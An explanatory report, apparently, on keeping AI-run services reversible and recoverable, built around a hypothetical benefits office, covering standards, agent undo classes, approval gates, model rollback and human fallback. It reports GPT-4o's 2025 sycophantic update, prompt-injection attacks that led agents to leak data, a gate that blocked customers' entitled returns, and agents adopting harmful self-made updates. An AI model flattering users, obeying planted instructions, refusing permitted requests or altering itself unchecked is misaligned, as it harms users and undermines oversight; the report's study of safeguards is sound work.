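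Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to EU safety legislation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, places systems that govern access to essential services in the first group, so the 2027 date should cover benefit claims. Systems already in use by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, so the benefits office may have almost four years left.

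The AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) goes further on continuity, but it is voluntary. It calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. An organisation can meet this by stopping the system. The *Manage* section of the accompanying NIST Playbook also suggests that organisations regularly review their plans for backup systems that would keep operations going, but it doesn't propose a minimum level of service or a deadline. The framework's trigger is also narrow. It might not cover a provider tripling its price, because the system may still perform exactly as intended. NIST says organisations can use as many or as few of the Playbook's suggestions as they like, and it is revising the framework.

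ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024), a technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems, treats taking control as a process. Its scope includes how control passes from one party to another, the cost of the transfer, how to respond to uncertainty during it, and how to verify that it works. An organisation could use these ideas to write the timing and cost parts of a clause. But the scope covers control over the system and doesn't include a minimum level of service for the work the system was doing.

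IEEE 7009, a standard from the engineering association IEEE, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. A system fails safely if its failure doesn't cause harm, as when a train brakes automatically after losing its signal. Stopping is usually safe for a train, but a benefits office causes harm if it stops operating. Fail-safe design alone doesn't ensure continued service, so a buyer who needs it should also specify a minimum level of service.

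Unlike all of these, Herrmann's "intervenability", which builds on work he published with Albrecht Schmidt in 2017, lets users temporarily change what an automated system does without fully stopping it. The system then takes over again. One of his examples is the automatic braking system in trucks. Cars joining a motorway can trigger unwanted braking, so some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. A button that suspended it for a set time would prevent that. Herrmann ranks interventions in six levels by mental effort, from pausing a process to changing several linked processes while watching for side effects. Users should be able to see when an intervention begins and ends, undo its effects, and record why they made it. If they keep making the same correction, somebody should change the system permanently.

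Herrmann derived the levels from a theory of how people plan their actions, and he notes that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind to test. Such an interface would help the benefits office with everyday problems. A clerk could hold back one type of refusal for a week while the provider investigated it, and the other claims would go through as usual. But this works only while the AI system stays active in the background, so the office will still need its 60 clerks if the provider goes out of business.

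## Making an AI agent's actions undoable

The benefits office's clause covers taking claims away from the AI system, but the office also has to deal with what the system did before then. Suppose the system is an agent, meaning it acts through software tools as well as producing answers. When it refuses a claim, it changes the claimant's record, stops her payments and sends her a letter. If the refusal was wrong, the office can correct the record, but the claimant has already read the letter.

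According to *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), an agent's action can be reversed exactly only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the principal (here the office) can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen the change or acted on it. A log of every change may meet only the first condition. If the agent overwrites a claimant's bank details, the log will contain the old ones, but perhaps only the provider's engineers can restore them, and by the time they do, a payment may have gone to a stranger.

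Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five classes, each with a suggested rule for whether an agent may act alone. The examples here are from the benefits office.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | May the agent act alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changes | Reading a claimant's file | Yes |
| R1, restorable | Writing back the saved earlier state | Editing an internal note after saving the old version | Yes, but it must tell someone afterwards |
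| R2, compensable | A further action with a known, limited cost | Booking a medical assessment that the office can cancel for a fixed fee | Only within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Removing a clerk's access to the claims database | No, it must ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough | Sending a claimant's medical details to her landlord | Never |

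An action's worst effect determines its class, and a tool that nobody has classified counts as R4. A person can still authorise an R4 action. An office can move some actions into R1 by saving the earlier state, as long as the software confirms the copy before the agent acts. This doesn't work for disclosures, because restoring the earlier state doesn't erase what people have learned.

### How reliable the labels are

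Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to software. They put 333 tools in R0, meaning they change nothing, and 115 in R4, meaning they can do something irreversible. By their count, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything are in R4. The labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi wrote with AI assistance. Each label describes a tool's broadest effect, so the counts don't show how often agents do irreversible things in practice.

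Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi agreed with the draft label for 75 of them, chose a higher class for 67 and chose a lower one for six. The disagreement was greatest for R1, the class that lets an agent change things without asking. Sufi left one of the 31 tools with that label in R1 and moved the other 30 to a higher class.

The check was not independent because Sufi is one of the paper's two authors and approved most of the ratings in batches proposed by an AI system. Some of the disagreement is about which side effects to count, such as an automatic notification that an outsider might see, but an office has to settle the same question before it lets an agent act. If two readings of one definition give different ratings for nearly every R1 tool, the office should test its own undo procedures before it relies on a published label.

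The result of such a test can depend on details that a label leaves out. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab containing unsaved text in a simple text box and then reopened it, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari.

### Undoing a mistake without erasing later work

Restoring a perfect copy of an earlier state can still do damage. In one experiment, Waghmare and Sufi changed one paragraph of a file, as an agent might, and then a different paragraph, as a colleague might. In all four versions of the test, restoring the copy from before the agent's edit removed the mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A more careful procedure compared the original file, the agent's version and the current version, and removed only the agent's change. If both edits had touched the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

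The same thing happened in a database when they created a table, added a row as a later user would, and then undid the first step by deleting the table. The database looked exactly as it had at the start, so a test that compared only the start and end states would have counted the undo as a success, even though the later user's row was gone.

Another test used Git, a program that records successive versions of files. A common undo command removes the latest recorded change. When another contributor had recorded a change after the agent's, the command removed the contributor's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

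Suppose the benefits office's agent enters the wrong rent on Monday and a clerk records the claimant's new address on Tuesday. If the office restores Monday morning's copy of her record on Wednesday, the rent will be right again, but the next letter will go to her old address. The office should instead reset only the rent, and only if nobody has changed it since. Waghmare and Sufi tested a similar rule on database rows, and it preserved the later work each time. But their tests were small and artificial, and never included two people writing at the same moment.

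### Compensating for what nobody can restore

Database designers faced a related problem in the 1980s. A long transaction could hold parts of a database until it finished, making many shorter ones wait. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed splitting the long transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, so that other users' transactions could run in between. If the saga can't finish, the database runs compensating transactions to amend what the saga has already done.

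By the time an action is undone, other people may have used its results, so compensation can't simply restore the old data. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a method that offsets a transaction's effect while leaving later work intact. The outcome may differ from what it would have been without the original transaction. *Enterprise Integration Patterns*, a guide to connecting business software, gives two examples. Reversing a bank transfer leaves two transfers on record, and a company that has posted a letter in error can phone the customer and ask her to ignore it.

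*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to AI agents. In its main example, agents book a flight from San Francisco to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. The system pairs each booking with an action that cancels it. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight, and revises the plan. It works backwards because later bookings depend on earlier ones.

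To do this, the system needs a record of what it booked, on what terms, and which bookings depend on others. SagaLLM keeps this record separately because language models lose track of these facts. In one test, Chang and Geng asked Claude 3.7 to reorganise a family dinner after a flight delay. Its plan left the oven unattended, although the instructions required someone to stay with it. Their experiments used planning problems like this one, so they are weak evidence about how reliably an agent could cancel real bookings.

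Compensation can also fail, so Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction Pattern* advises designers to make every corrective step safe to repeat. It also warns that each application needs its own compensation logic. Microsoft's guide to sagas calls the step after which earlier steps can no longer be undone the "pivot". When the benefits office refuses a claim, the pivot is probably sending the letter. If the agent completes its internal steps first and holds all letters until the evening, a clerk who spots a mistake that afternoon can still undo everything.

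Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) argue in *Revisable by Design* that such changes to tools and workflows matter more than a cleverer agent. They reason that better planning can't unsend an email, so the only way to make undoing easier is to give the agent tools that are better at reversing its actions or to postpone the irreversible steps. This is right about actions already taken, though a better agent might take fewer that need undoing.

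Zhai and colleagues also propose a "reversibility ratio", the share of an agent's tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. The ratio is easy to calculate, but it can mislead because it ignores how often the agent uses each tool. An agent with 19 reversible tools and one tool that sends letters would score 95%, even if it sent a letter about every claim.

### Deciding when an agent may act alone

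An office can avoid some of these problems by checking actions before the agent takes them. Waghmare and Sufi built a gate that asks for approval before any action in R2, R3 or R4. It also raises an action to R4 if the action could send data the agent has read to an outsider who isn't on an approved list.

Waghmare and Sufi tested the gate on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, doing simulated tasks such as banking and airline bookings. In 949 of the runs, testers had planted hostile instructions for the agent to find. Waghmare and Sufi could link 29 successful attacks to a particular action. The gate would have asked for approval before all 29, while a simple rule of asking before every change would have caught 18. The gate caught the other 11 because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. This precaution is sensible, since an agent can hide private data in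 the web address it requests, but it comes more from tracking where data might go than from the five classes.

In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) designed a gate that checks, before the agent acts, whether the action can be undone. For every tool, a person writes down in advance what would reverse its effects and how completely. An exact inverse scores up to 1, a cancellation with a fee scores less, and an action with lasting outside effects scores 0. The gate assembles the steps that would undo the proposed action and gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step. It blocks the action if that score is below 0.80 or if it can't find a complete sequence. The gate never tests the steps, so they may not work.

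Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The gate raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. For airline bookings, it raised the scores of the four weaker models by 0.11 to 0.18 points and lowered those of the two strongest. In the shop, it lowered the scores of five of the six models, plausibly because it blocked returns and exchanges that customers were entitled to request.

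It is also unclear whether the search for an inverse helped. In another test on airline bookings, Kang and colleagues allowed only actions with an exact inverse. Their list for the airline contained none, so the gate blocked nearly every change. One model's score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full gate, so refusing changes may have worked just as well as searching for an inverse. The scores also measure whether the agent completed its task, so they can't show how much harm the gate prevented.

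A gate could instead let an agent take an action that is hard to reverse if little depends on it. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, take this approach with GuardedAct, a gate for AI systems that repair faults in online services. GuardedAct tries each proposed repair in a simulated copy of the service and estimates its "blast radius", B, which measures how many connected services the repair would degrade, giving more weight to busy services and longer disruption. It then calculates:

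rollback confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the incident, and r is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily people can reverse that type of repair. Cai and colleagues set r at 0.90 for returning to an earlier configuration, 0.45 for limiting incoming requests and 0.10 for a restart. If the result is at least 0.6, the system carries out the repair. Otherwise a person decides. Suppose an AI system proposes four repairs:

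| Proposed repair | B | r | Rollback confidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a central service | 2.0 | 0.10 | 1 − 1.0 × 0.90 = 0.10 | Ask a person |
| Restart a minor service | 0.8 | 0.10 | 1 − 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.64 | Act |
| Limit incoming requests | 1.0 | 0.45 | 1 − 0.5 × 0.55 = 0.73 | Act |
| Return to an earlier configuration | 2.0 | 0.90 | 1 − 1.0 × 0.10 = 0.90 | Act |

The formula's weakness is that it compares each repair only with the others on the list. The minor restart passes because the list includes something worse. If it were the only proposal, its score would drop to 0.10. If all four repairs did ten times as much damage, none of the scores would change. A return to an earlier configuration always scores at least 0.90, so the gate would never refer one to a person, however disruptive it was. An absolute limit on the blast radius would fix this.

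GuardedAct still outperformed a model acting without any checks in 500 trials on a test network. Its repairs damaged 5.2% of the services that had been working, compared with 25.6% for the unchecked model, and it repaired 87.4% of faults within five minutes, compared with 64%. Restricting the model to five types of repair accounted for more than half of the drop in damage, reducing the figure to 14.2%. But people had to review 35% of the proposed actions.

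Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), of Google DeepMind, extend the idea from single actions to whole tasks in *Intelligent AI Delegation*. They would give agents standing permission for routine tasks that are easy to reverse and not critical. In high-stakes work, an agent would get permission only for the task at hand, with human approval where appropriate. It would also have to ask for confirmation before doing anything irreversible. If part of a reversible task failed, the system could automatically reassign that part to another agent, but after a failure in an irreversible and critical task, it would have to stop the work or refer the failure to a person.

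This proposal includes no experiments. Stopping an agent partway through a task can also cause harm. If the agent stops after cutting off a claimant's payments but before sending the letter that explains why, she has neither money nor an explanation. The office would therefore need a compensating action for every point at which the agent might stop.

### Long chains of actions

Small chances of failure add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps on each claim, and the office can undo each step with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The probability that it can undo all 20 is 0.98^20, or about 0.67. If a faulty update affects 300 claims, around 100 of them will include at least one step that the office can't undo. To raise the probability of undoing all 20 steps to 0.90, the office would need a probability of about 0.995 for each step.

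In practice the steps may not be independent. If they all rely on the same backup, they will tend to succeed or fail together. The office would be able to restore the whole chain more than 67% of the time, but when the backup failed, the office could lose all 20 steps.

POLAR scores a sequence by its weakest step, regardless of length. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 get 0.98 overall and easily pass the 0.80 threshold. Kang and colleagues don't present the score as a probability, but an office that read it as one would be far too confident about long chains. Checking the agent's work every five steps could reduce the problem, because a mistake caught at a check would require undoing at most five steps, which would succeed about 90% of the time.

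### What undo cannot reach

If the agent emails a claimant's medical details to her landlord, the office can delete its own copy and ask him to delete his, but he will still know about her illness. Restoring an earlier version of the agent wouldn't change that. Only preventing the disclosure fully protects her, which is why Waghmare and Sufi's gate gives so much weight to where data might go.

Harm can also happen before anyone corrects an error, as it did to the claimant who lost her flat. An office could easily class a stopped payment as compensable, since it can pay the money later at a known cost. Waghmare and Sufi warn that even a compensable action can do serious harm, so an office has to judge severity separately. It could also wait a few days before carrying out the agent's decisions to stop payments, so that clerks have time to find errors before anyone is hurt.

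A person can properly check only a limited number of requests to approve risky actions. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "alarm fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start to approve them without proper checks. Sorting actions by reversibility did not reduce the number of requests in Waghmare and Sufi's test. Over 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate, which sorts actions this way, would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for the simple rule of asking before every change.

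The benefits office would have this problem immediately. Under Waghmare and Sufi's classes, every decision letter is R4 because it delivers information to someone outside the office. A person would therefore have to approve all 9,000 of the system's letters each day, but the 40 clerks have time to review only 1,000.

The office would do better to have the clerks check only the refusals. If a tenth of the letters are refusals, the clerks could review all 900 properly and let the approvals go out unchecked. The office couldn't recall a mistaken approval either, but it wouldn't leave a claimant without her rent money.

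## Rolling back a model and failing in stages

Clerks who check every refusal can catch a faulty model's mistakes, but if the mistakes began after an update, the office will also want to restore the earlier version. That alone may not be enough, because the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, stored memory and surrounding software.

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, recommends that organisations treat rollback as a tested recovery procedure and prepare a package for it in advance. For the claims system, the package might contain:

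| Part | What to save | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The exact, dated version | A general product name may lead to a newer model |
| Prompts | The full text of the standing instructions | The old model follows instructions written for the new one |
| Settings | Values such as the confidence below which a claim goes to a clerk | The system sends too few claims to clerks |
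| Memory | A dated copy and a description of its format | The old version misreads newer entries |
| Tools | The version of each program the agent uses | The agent calls a function that no longer exists |
| Permissions | What the agent may read and change | The old version keeps powers that the office gave only to the new one |
| Routing | Which claims go to which version | Some claims still go to the faulty version |

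The office should save and restore these parts as a set, because restoring only some of them may create a combination that nobody has tested.

### A rollback, step by step

Suppose the provider offers version 8 of the model to replace version 7. For agents that can change records, Lonkar suggests starting in "shadow mode" or having a person approve each action. In shadow mode, version 8 processes real claims but the office doesn't act on its decisions. If that goes well, the office gives version 8 a twentieth of the system's work, or 450 claims a day, in a limited release that engineers call a canary.

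Before the release starts, the office decides what would end it and who has the authority to do so. If a tenth of decisions are refusals, the clerks can check all 45 refusals that version 8 makes each day. The head of claims must stop the release if more than five are wrong on any day. Version 8 must not change its own prompts or memory during the release, or the office will approve a different version from the one it tested.

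On the second day, the clerks find 12 wrong refusals. The rollback then has four steps:

1. *Switch.* The office pauses version 8's unfinished claims and sends all new ones to version 7, with the prompts, settings, tools and permissions saved with it.
2. *Restore the data.* Staff reverse version 8's changes to claimants' records, without erasing later work, and reopen the 90 or so claims it has refused.
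3. *Check.* Version 7 processes 200 past claims with known answers, plus some records created since the update, in case their format has changed.
4. *Return to full service.* Version 7 takes back the paused claims in small batches, and clerks check the first batch before releasing the next.

If the office had given version 8 all the work at once, it would have had about 1,800 refusals to reopen instead of 90.

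### When an agent has changed its own memory

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, memory or procedures as they learn from their work, so a new version can go into use without anyone releasing it. Suppose the claims agent starts recording rents by the week instead of the month. If the office restores the old prompt but not the old memory, the agent will read a weekly rent of €200 as a monthly one and underpay the claimant.

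Lonkar's remedies are to restore a snapshot of the memory or to run a reversible migration, which here would convert the weekly rents back to monthly ones. Restoring a snapshot is simpler but loses everything the agent has correctly recorded since it was taken. To choose the right snapshot, the office needs to know when the problem began, so it should log every change to the memory with its date and source.

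It's better to stop a bad change before the agent adopts it. Lonkar proposes freezing each self-generated update and testing it on fresh cases. An automated evaluator can do most of the scoring, but only if someone first compares its scores with a more trustworthy check on a separate sample to measure how much it overrates updates.

Lonkar simulated 3,000 series of ten updates, in which each update had an even chance of being harmful. Harmful updates lowered the true score by 0.10, but the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25, so the harmful ones seemed to raise the score by 0.15, well above the 0.05 needed to pass. A gate that used the evaluator's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series, about as many as would be expected to contain one. A gate that corrected for the evaluator's bias accepted none. But when the correction came from an unrepresentative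 sample that put the bias at only 0.05, the gate accepted harmful updates in all 3,000 series.

These results follow almost directly from the numbers Lonkar chose and don't involve a real agent. The method also takes a lot of labor. In one of Lonkar's examples, the first update needs 67,651 cases just to measure the evaluator's optimism on a single score. If each case took as long as an ordinary claim, the office's 40 clerks would need 34 working days to process them. An office that can't spare that time could instead forbid the agent to change its own memory format or instructions.

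### When the provider controls the old version

All of this assumes that version 7 still exists, which is up to the provider if it runs the model on its own computers.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, and it flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the release on a Friday and recognised the problem by Sunday. That night it changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked, but only OpenAI could carry it out. A user who noticed the fault on Friday could stop using GPT-4o but couldn't restore the earlier version.

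That August, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5. It restored access after some paying users said they needed more time to move their work (OpenAI, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, assured users of ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). Most users got 15 days' notice of the retirement, from 29 January to 13 February 2026. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

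An organisation that builds its own software on a model usually reaches it through an API, an interface for programs, and gets longer notice before the model is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get only two weeks. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Requests to a model fail once it is retired. Amazon and Google, which also offer Anthropic's models, set their own retirement dates.

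Customers can't fully rely on these minimums. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would leave the API on 14 January 2027, which is three months' notice for what seem to be generally available models. Providers also sometimes keep retired models available. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying users and, by request, through its API. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity for a retired model. The office could ask for continued access in its contract, but it may not get it.

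Other parts of the rollback package can disappear too. When OpenAI shuts down a model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned versions that customers have trained further on their own examples. OpenAI will stop accepting new self-service fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before GPT-4.1 shuts down, so customers with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it and be unable to train a replacement the same way. OpenAI also plans to remove customers' stored reusable prompts on 30 November 2026.

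The model may also be built into another company's product. Make, which sells workflow automation software, warned in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that workflows using two older Claude models would fail after that date. An office that doesn't know which model its software uses could miss such a warning.

The office can keep its own copies of its prompts and test claims, and it can specify a dated version of the model. It can also switch to a new version early, which leaves more time to go back if needed. If the provider gives 60 days' notice, switching after 20 days leaves 40 days to go back, while switching after 50 leaves ten. Once the old version shuts down, the office has to fall back on another provider, a model it runs itself, or its clerks.

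### An order of retreat

An office that can't restore a good version of a model can stop using AI in stages. This approach, called graceful degradation, means losing functions in a planned order so that the most important ones continue longest.

Suppose the office has the 60 clerks at work that its clause requires. A clerk can decide 50 claims a day alone, or perhaps 100 if the AI system has gathered the evidence and drafted a decision. Suppose also that fixed rules could decide 2,000 of the non-urgent claims, such as renewals where nothing has changed. The office could then retreat in stages:

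| Stage | Claims decided per day | Move down to this stage when | Move back up from it when |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Full AI, with clerks taking 1,000 claims | 10,000 | Normal service | Not applicable |
| 2. AI drafts, clerks decide | 6,000 | A weekly check of 400 refusals finds more than 10 wrong | Two weekly checks in a row find no more than five wrong refusals among 400 drafts |
| 3. Fixed rules decide simple claims, clerks decide urgent ones | 5,000 | The check finds more than 20 wrong, the system is down for four working hours, or a court requires it | A repaired system makes no more than 10 wrong refusals out of 400 in shadow mode |
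| 4. Clerks decide urgent claims only | 3,000 | The rules are out of date or their software fails | The corrected rules give the right answer on 200 recent simple claims |

The limits for moving back from stage 2 are stricter than those for entering it, so that the office doesn't switch back and forth every week. An independent reviewer approves each return, as the clause requires. The office can also skip a stage, and an outage would take it straight from stage 1 to stage 3.

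The middle stages are worth having because the backlog grows more slowly. After 60 working days, 420,000 people would be waiting at stage 4, compared with 240,000 at stage 2. But stage 2 protects claimants only if the clerks really check the drafts, and at 100 claims a day they have less than five minutes per claim. All the stages depend on having enough clerks. With only 40, the office could still decide every urgent claim at stage 2, but not at stages 3 and 4.

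### When wrong answers arrive on time

Measures of speed and availability will reveal an outage, but not the silent degradation that Shelby warns about, so the office also needs triggers based on whether the decisions are correct.

User approval is a poor way to detect a model that is too eager to please. Before OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the pre-release tests specifically measured sycophancy. The benefits office would have a similar problem if it relied on complaints, because people rarely complain about receiving money they aren't owed.

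A better check is to have clerks decide a random sample of claims, including both approvals and refusals, without seeing the system's answers, and then compare their decisions with the system's. The office also has to set the error threshold carefully. If 5% of refusals are wrong, about 225 people a week are refused money they should get, but a sample of 400 will contain more than 20 errors only 44% of the time. It will contain more than 10 about 99% of the time, so stage 2 uses the lower threshold. If the usual error rate is 1%, that threshold will cause a false alarm about once in seven years.

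A gradual decline is harder to catch. If the office compares each update only with the version before it and accepts a loss of one percentage point each time, it could lose 12 points over 12 updates while passing every test. Lonkar would compare every update with one fixed reference version and, whenever the reference has to change, add the loss allowed in that change to a running total. A provider may retire the reference model, but the office can keep a set of past claims with correct answers and update the set when the benefit rules change.

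### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had planned for broken traffic lights, but its plan depended on a small group of remote workers. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends one of these workers a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's driverless cars crossed more than 7,000 traffic lights without power that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) said that the surge in requests began at about 5 p.m. and that it suspended service at about 5:55 p.m. It counted 829 of its cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593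 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops, the car resumed driving by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The stops still did harm. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. People had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo disclosed at a public hearing the following March that it had about 70 remote assistants. City staff called the company's emergency hotline 31 times during the power cut, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

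Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. Stopping to ask a person is sensible for one car, but it fails when hundreds of cars have the same problem at once. Waymo introduced the confirmation checks early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to the size of its fleet.

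Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes should help in the next power cut, but not necessarily in an emergency that Waymo hasn't foreseen. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Extra staff would cost more but could help with a wider range of problems.

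When heavy rain flooded the city's streets in November 2026, Waymo scaled back in a more orderly way, reducing its fleet before pausing the service. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

The benefits office could have the same problem at stage 1. On a normal day, the system leaves 1,000 claims to the clerks. If a change in the benefit rules made the system unsure about 5,000, even 60 clerks could decide only 3,000 of them, and urgent claims might wait behind routine ones. So the office should also move to stage 3 whenever the system refers more claims in a day than the clerks can decide.

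## Keeping a fallback that people can run

The office's plan to retreat in stages depends on having 60 clerks who can still decide claims, but a list of 60 names doesn't show that they can. Shelby argues that a fallback that is documented but has no resources "is not a control". A firm that discovers such a fallback should treat it as a top-priority finding, even if nothing has gone wrong yet.

### What the clerks would need on the first day

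A human fallback needs enough staff, current skills, records that people can use without the AI system, working tools, authority to make decisions, and a way to train beginners. A shortage of any one of these limits the whole fallback. If 60 practised clerks come to work but only 45 have accounts on the old claims software, the office can decide only 2,250 of that day's 3,000 urgent claims.

Even if the office has kept every file, clerks who have worked for years from the AI system's summaries may not know where to find a tenancy agreement in the original papers. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described a similar risk in industrial plants, where operators used to computer displays might lose them in an emergency. She thought it sensible to wire the main instruments directly so that they would work without the computer. The office could keep original documents and past decisions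 in a plain database that clerks can search without the AI system.

The clerks will also have to take over half-finished claims. Bainbridge notes that plant operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly has to act on very little information. So the clerks need a short note for each open claim, readable without the AI system, that lists what evidence has arrived and what the office is still waiting for.

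Software settings can unintentionally take away a clerk's authority to pay claims. If the payment program releases money only after the AI system approves a claim, a clerk could decide 50 claims by hand and be unable to pay any of them. The office has to give clerks permission to release payments before the fallback is needed.

A shortage of newly trained clerks takes longest to fix. The AI system handles most of the routine claims and leaves the difficult ones to the clerks, so new recruits have few simple claims to learn on. Bainbridge argued that working knowledge develops only through use and feedback. She reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. The office can avoid this by reserving some simple claims for recruits while it still has experienced clerks to teach them. Suppose six of its 60 clerks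 leave each year and each replacement starts on 25 simple claims a day. Even if all six replacements were training at once, the office would need to reserve only 150 of its 10,000 daily claims for them.

### How many clerks the office needs

If clerks who mostly supervise the AI system have slowed down by 30%, each will decide 35 claims a day instead of 50.

| Clerks at work | Claims per clerk per day | Urgent claims decided per day | Urgent claims waiting after ten working days |
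|---|---|---|---|
| 40, in practice | 50 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 40, out of practice | 35 | 1,400 | 16,000 |
| 60, out of practice | 35 | 2,100 | 9,000 |
| 60, in practice | 50 | 3,000 | None |
| 86, out of practice | 35 | 3,010 | None |

Sixty clerks who are out of practice decide barely more claims than 40 who are in practice. An office that hired 20 more people and then let everyone's skills lapse would spend an extra €1.2 million a year and gain almost no capacity. It would need 86 out-of-practice clerks to meet its service floor. The additional 26 would cost another €1.56 million a year, before allowing for illness and leave.

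The clerks would presumably speed up once they were deciding claims all day. But if 60 clerks went from 35 claims a day each to 50 in even steps over ten days, 4,500 urgent claims would be waiting at the end of the tenth day. Even at full speed, the 60 clerks could only keep up with new claims, so the backlog would remain until the system was running again or the office found more people.

The 30% is an assumption. Clerks who are out of practice might make more mistakes instead of slowing down, which could also breach the accuracy standard in the office's clause.

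### Evidence that unused skills decline

Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have spent years watching an automated process may have lost the skill to run it by the time they have to take over. They will probably take over when something has gone wrong, which demands more skill than usual. So the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. Her paper contains no data of its own.

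Computers have long done much of the work of flying an airliner, so pilots provide some data on how well people keep manual skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown for nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator with different amounts of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, although only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automation off.

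The pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle. Without the flight computer, only one of the 16 pilots navigated an arrival, an approach and an aborted landing without a significant error. Three descended below the published minimum altitude. When Casner and colleagues made the altimeter give false readings and disabled the warning system, 12 pilots followed the faulty instrument until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude.

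Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment with a similar result. Trained pilots who stopped flying for four months largely kept their control skills, but they got significantly worse at remembering procedures and tracking their position. Deciding a benefit claim relies mostly on mental skills like these, because a clerk has to remember which rules apply, keep track of the steps and notice when a document doesn't fit.

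Casner and colleagues had no comparison group and no earlier tests of the same pilots, so they can't show how much of the weakness came from automation. Some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing a false altimeter reading.

The most direct evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval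 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

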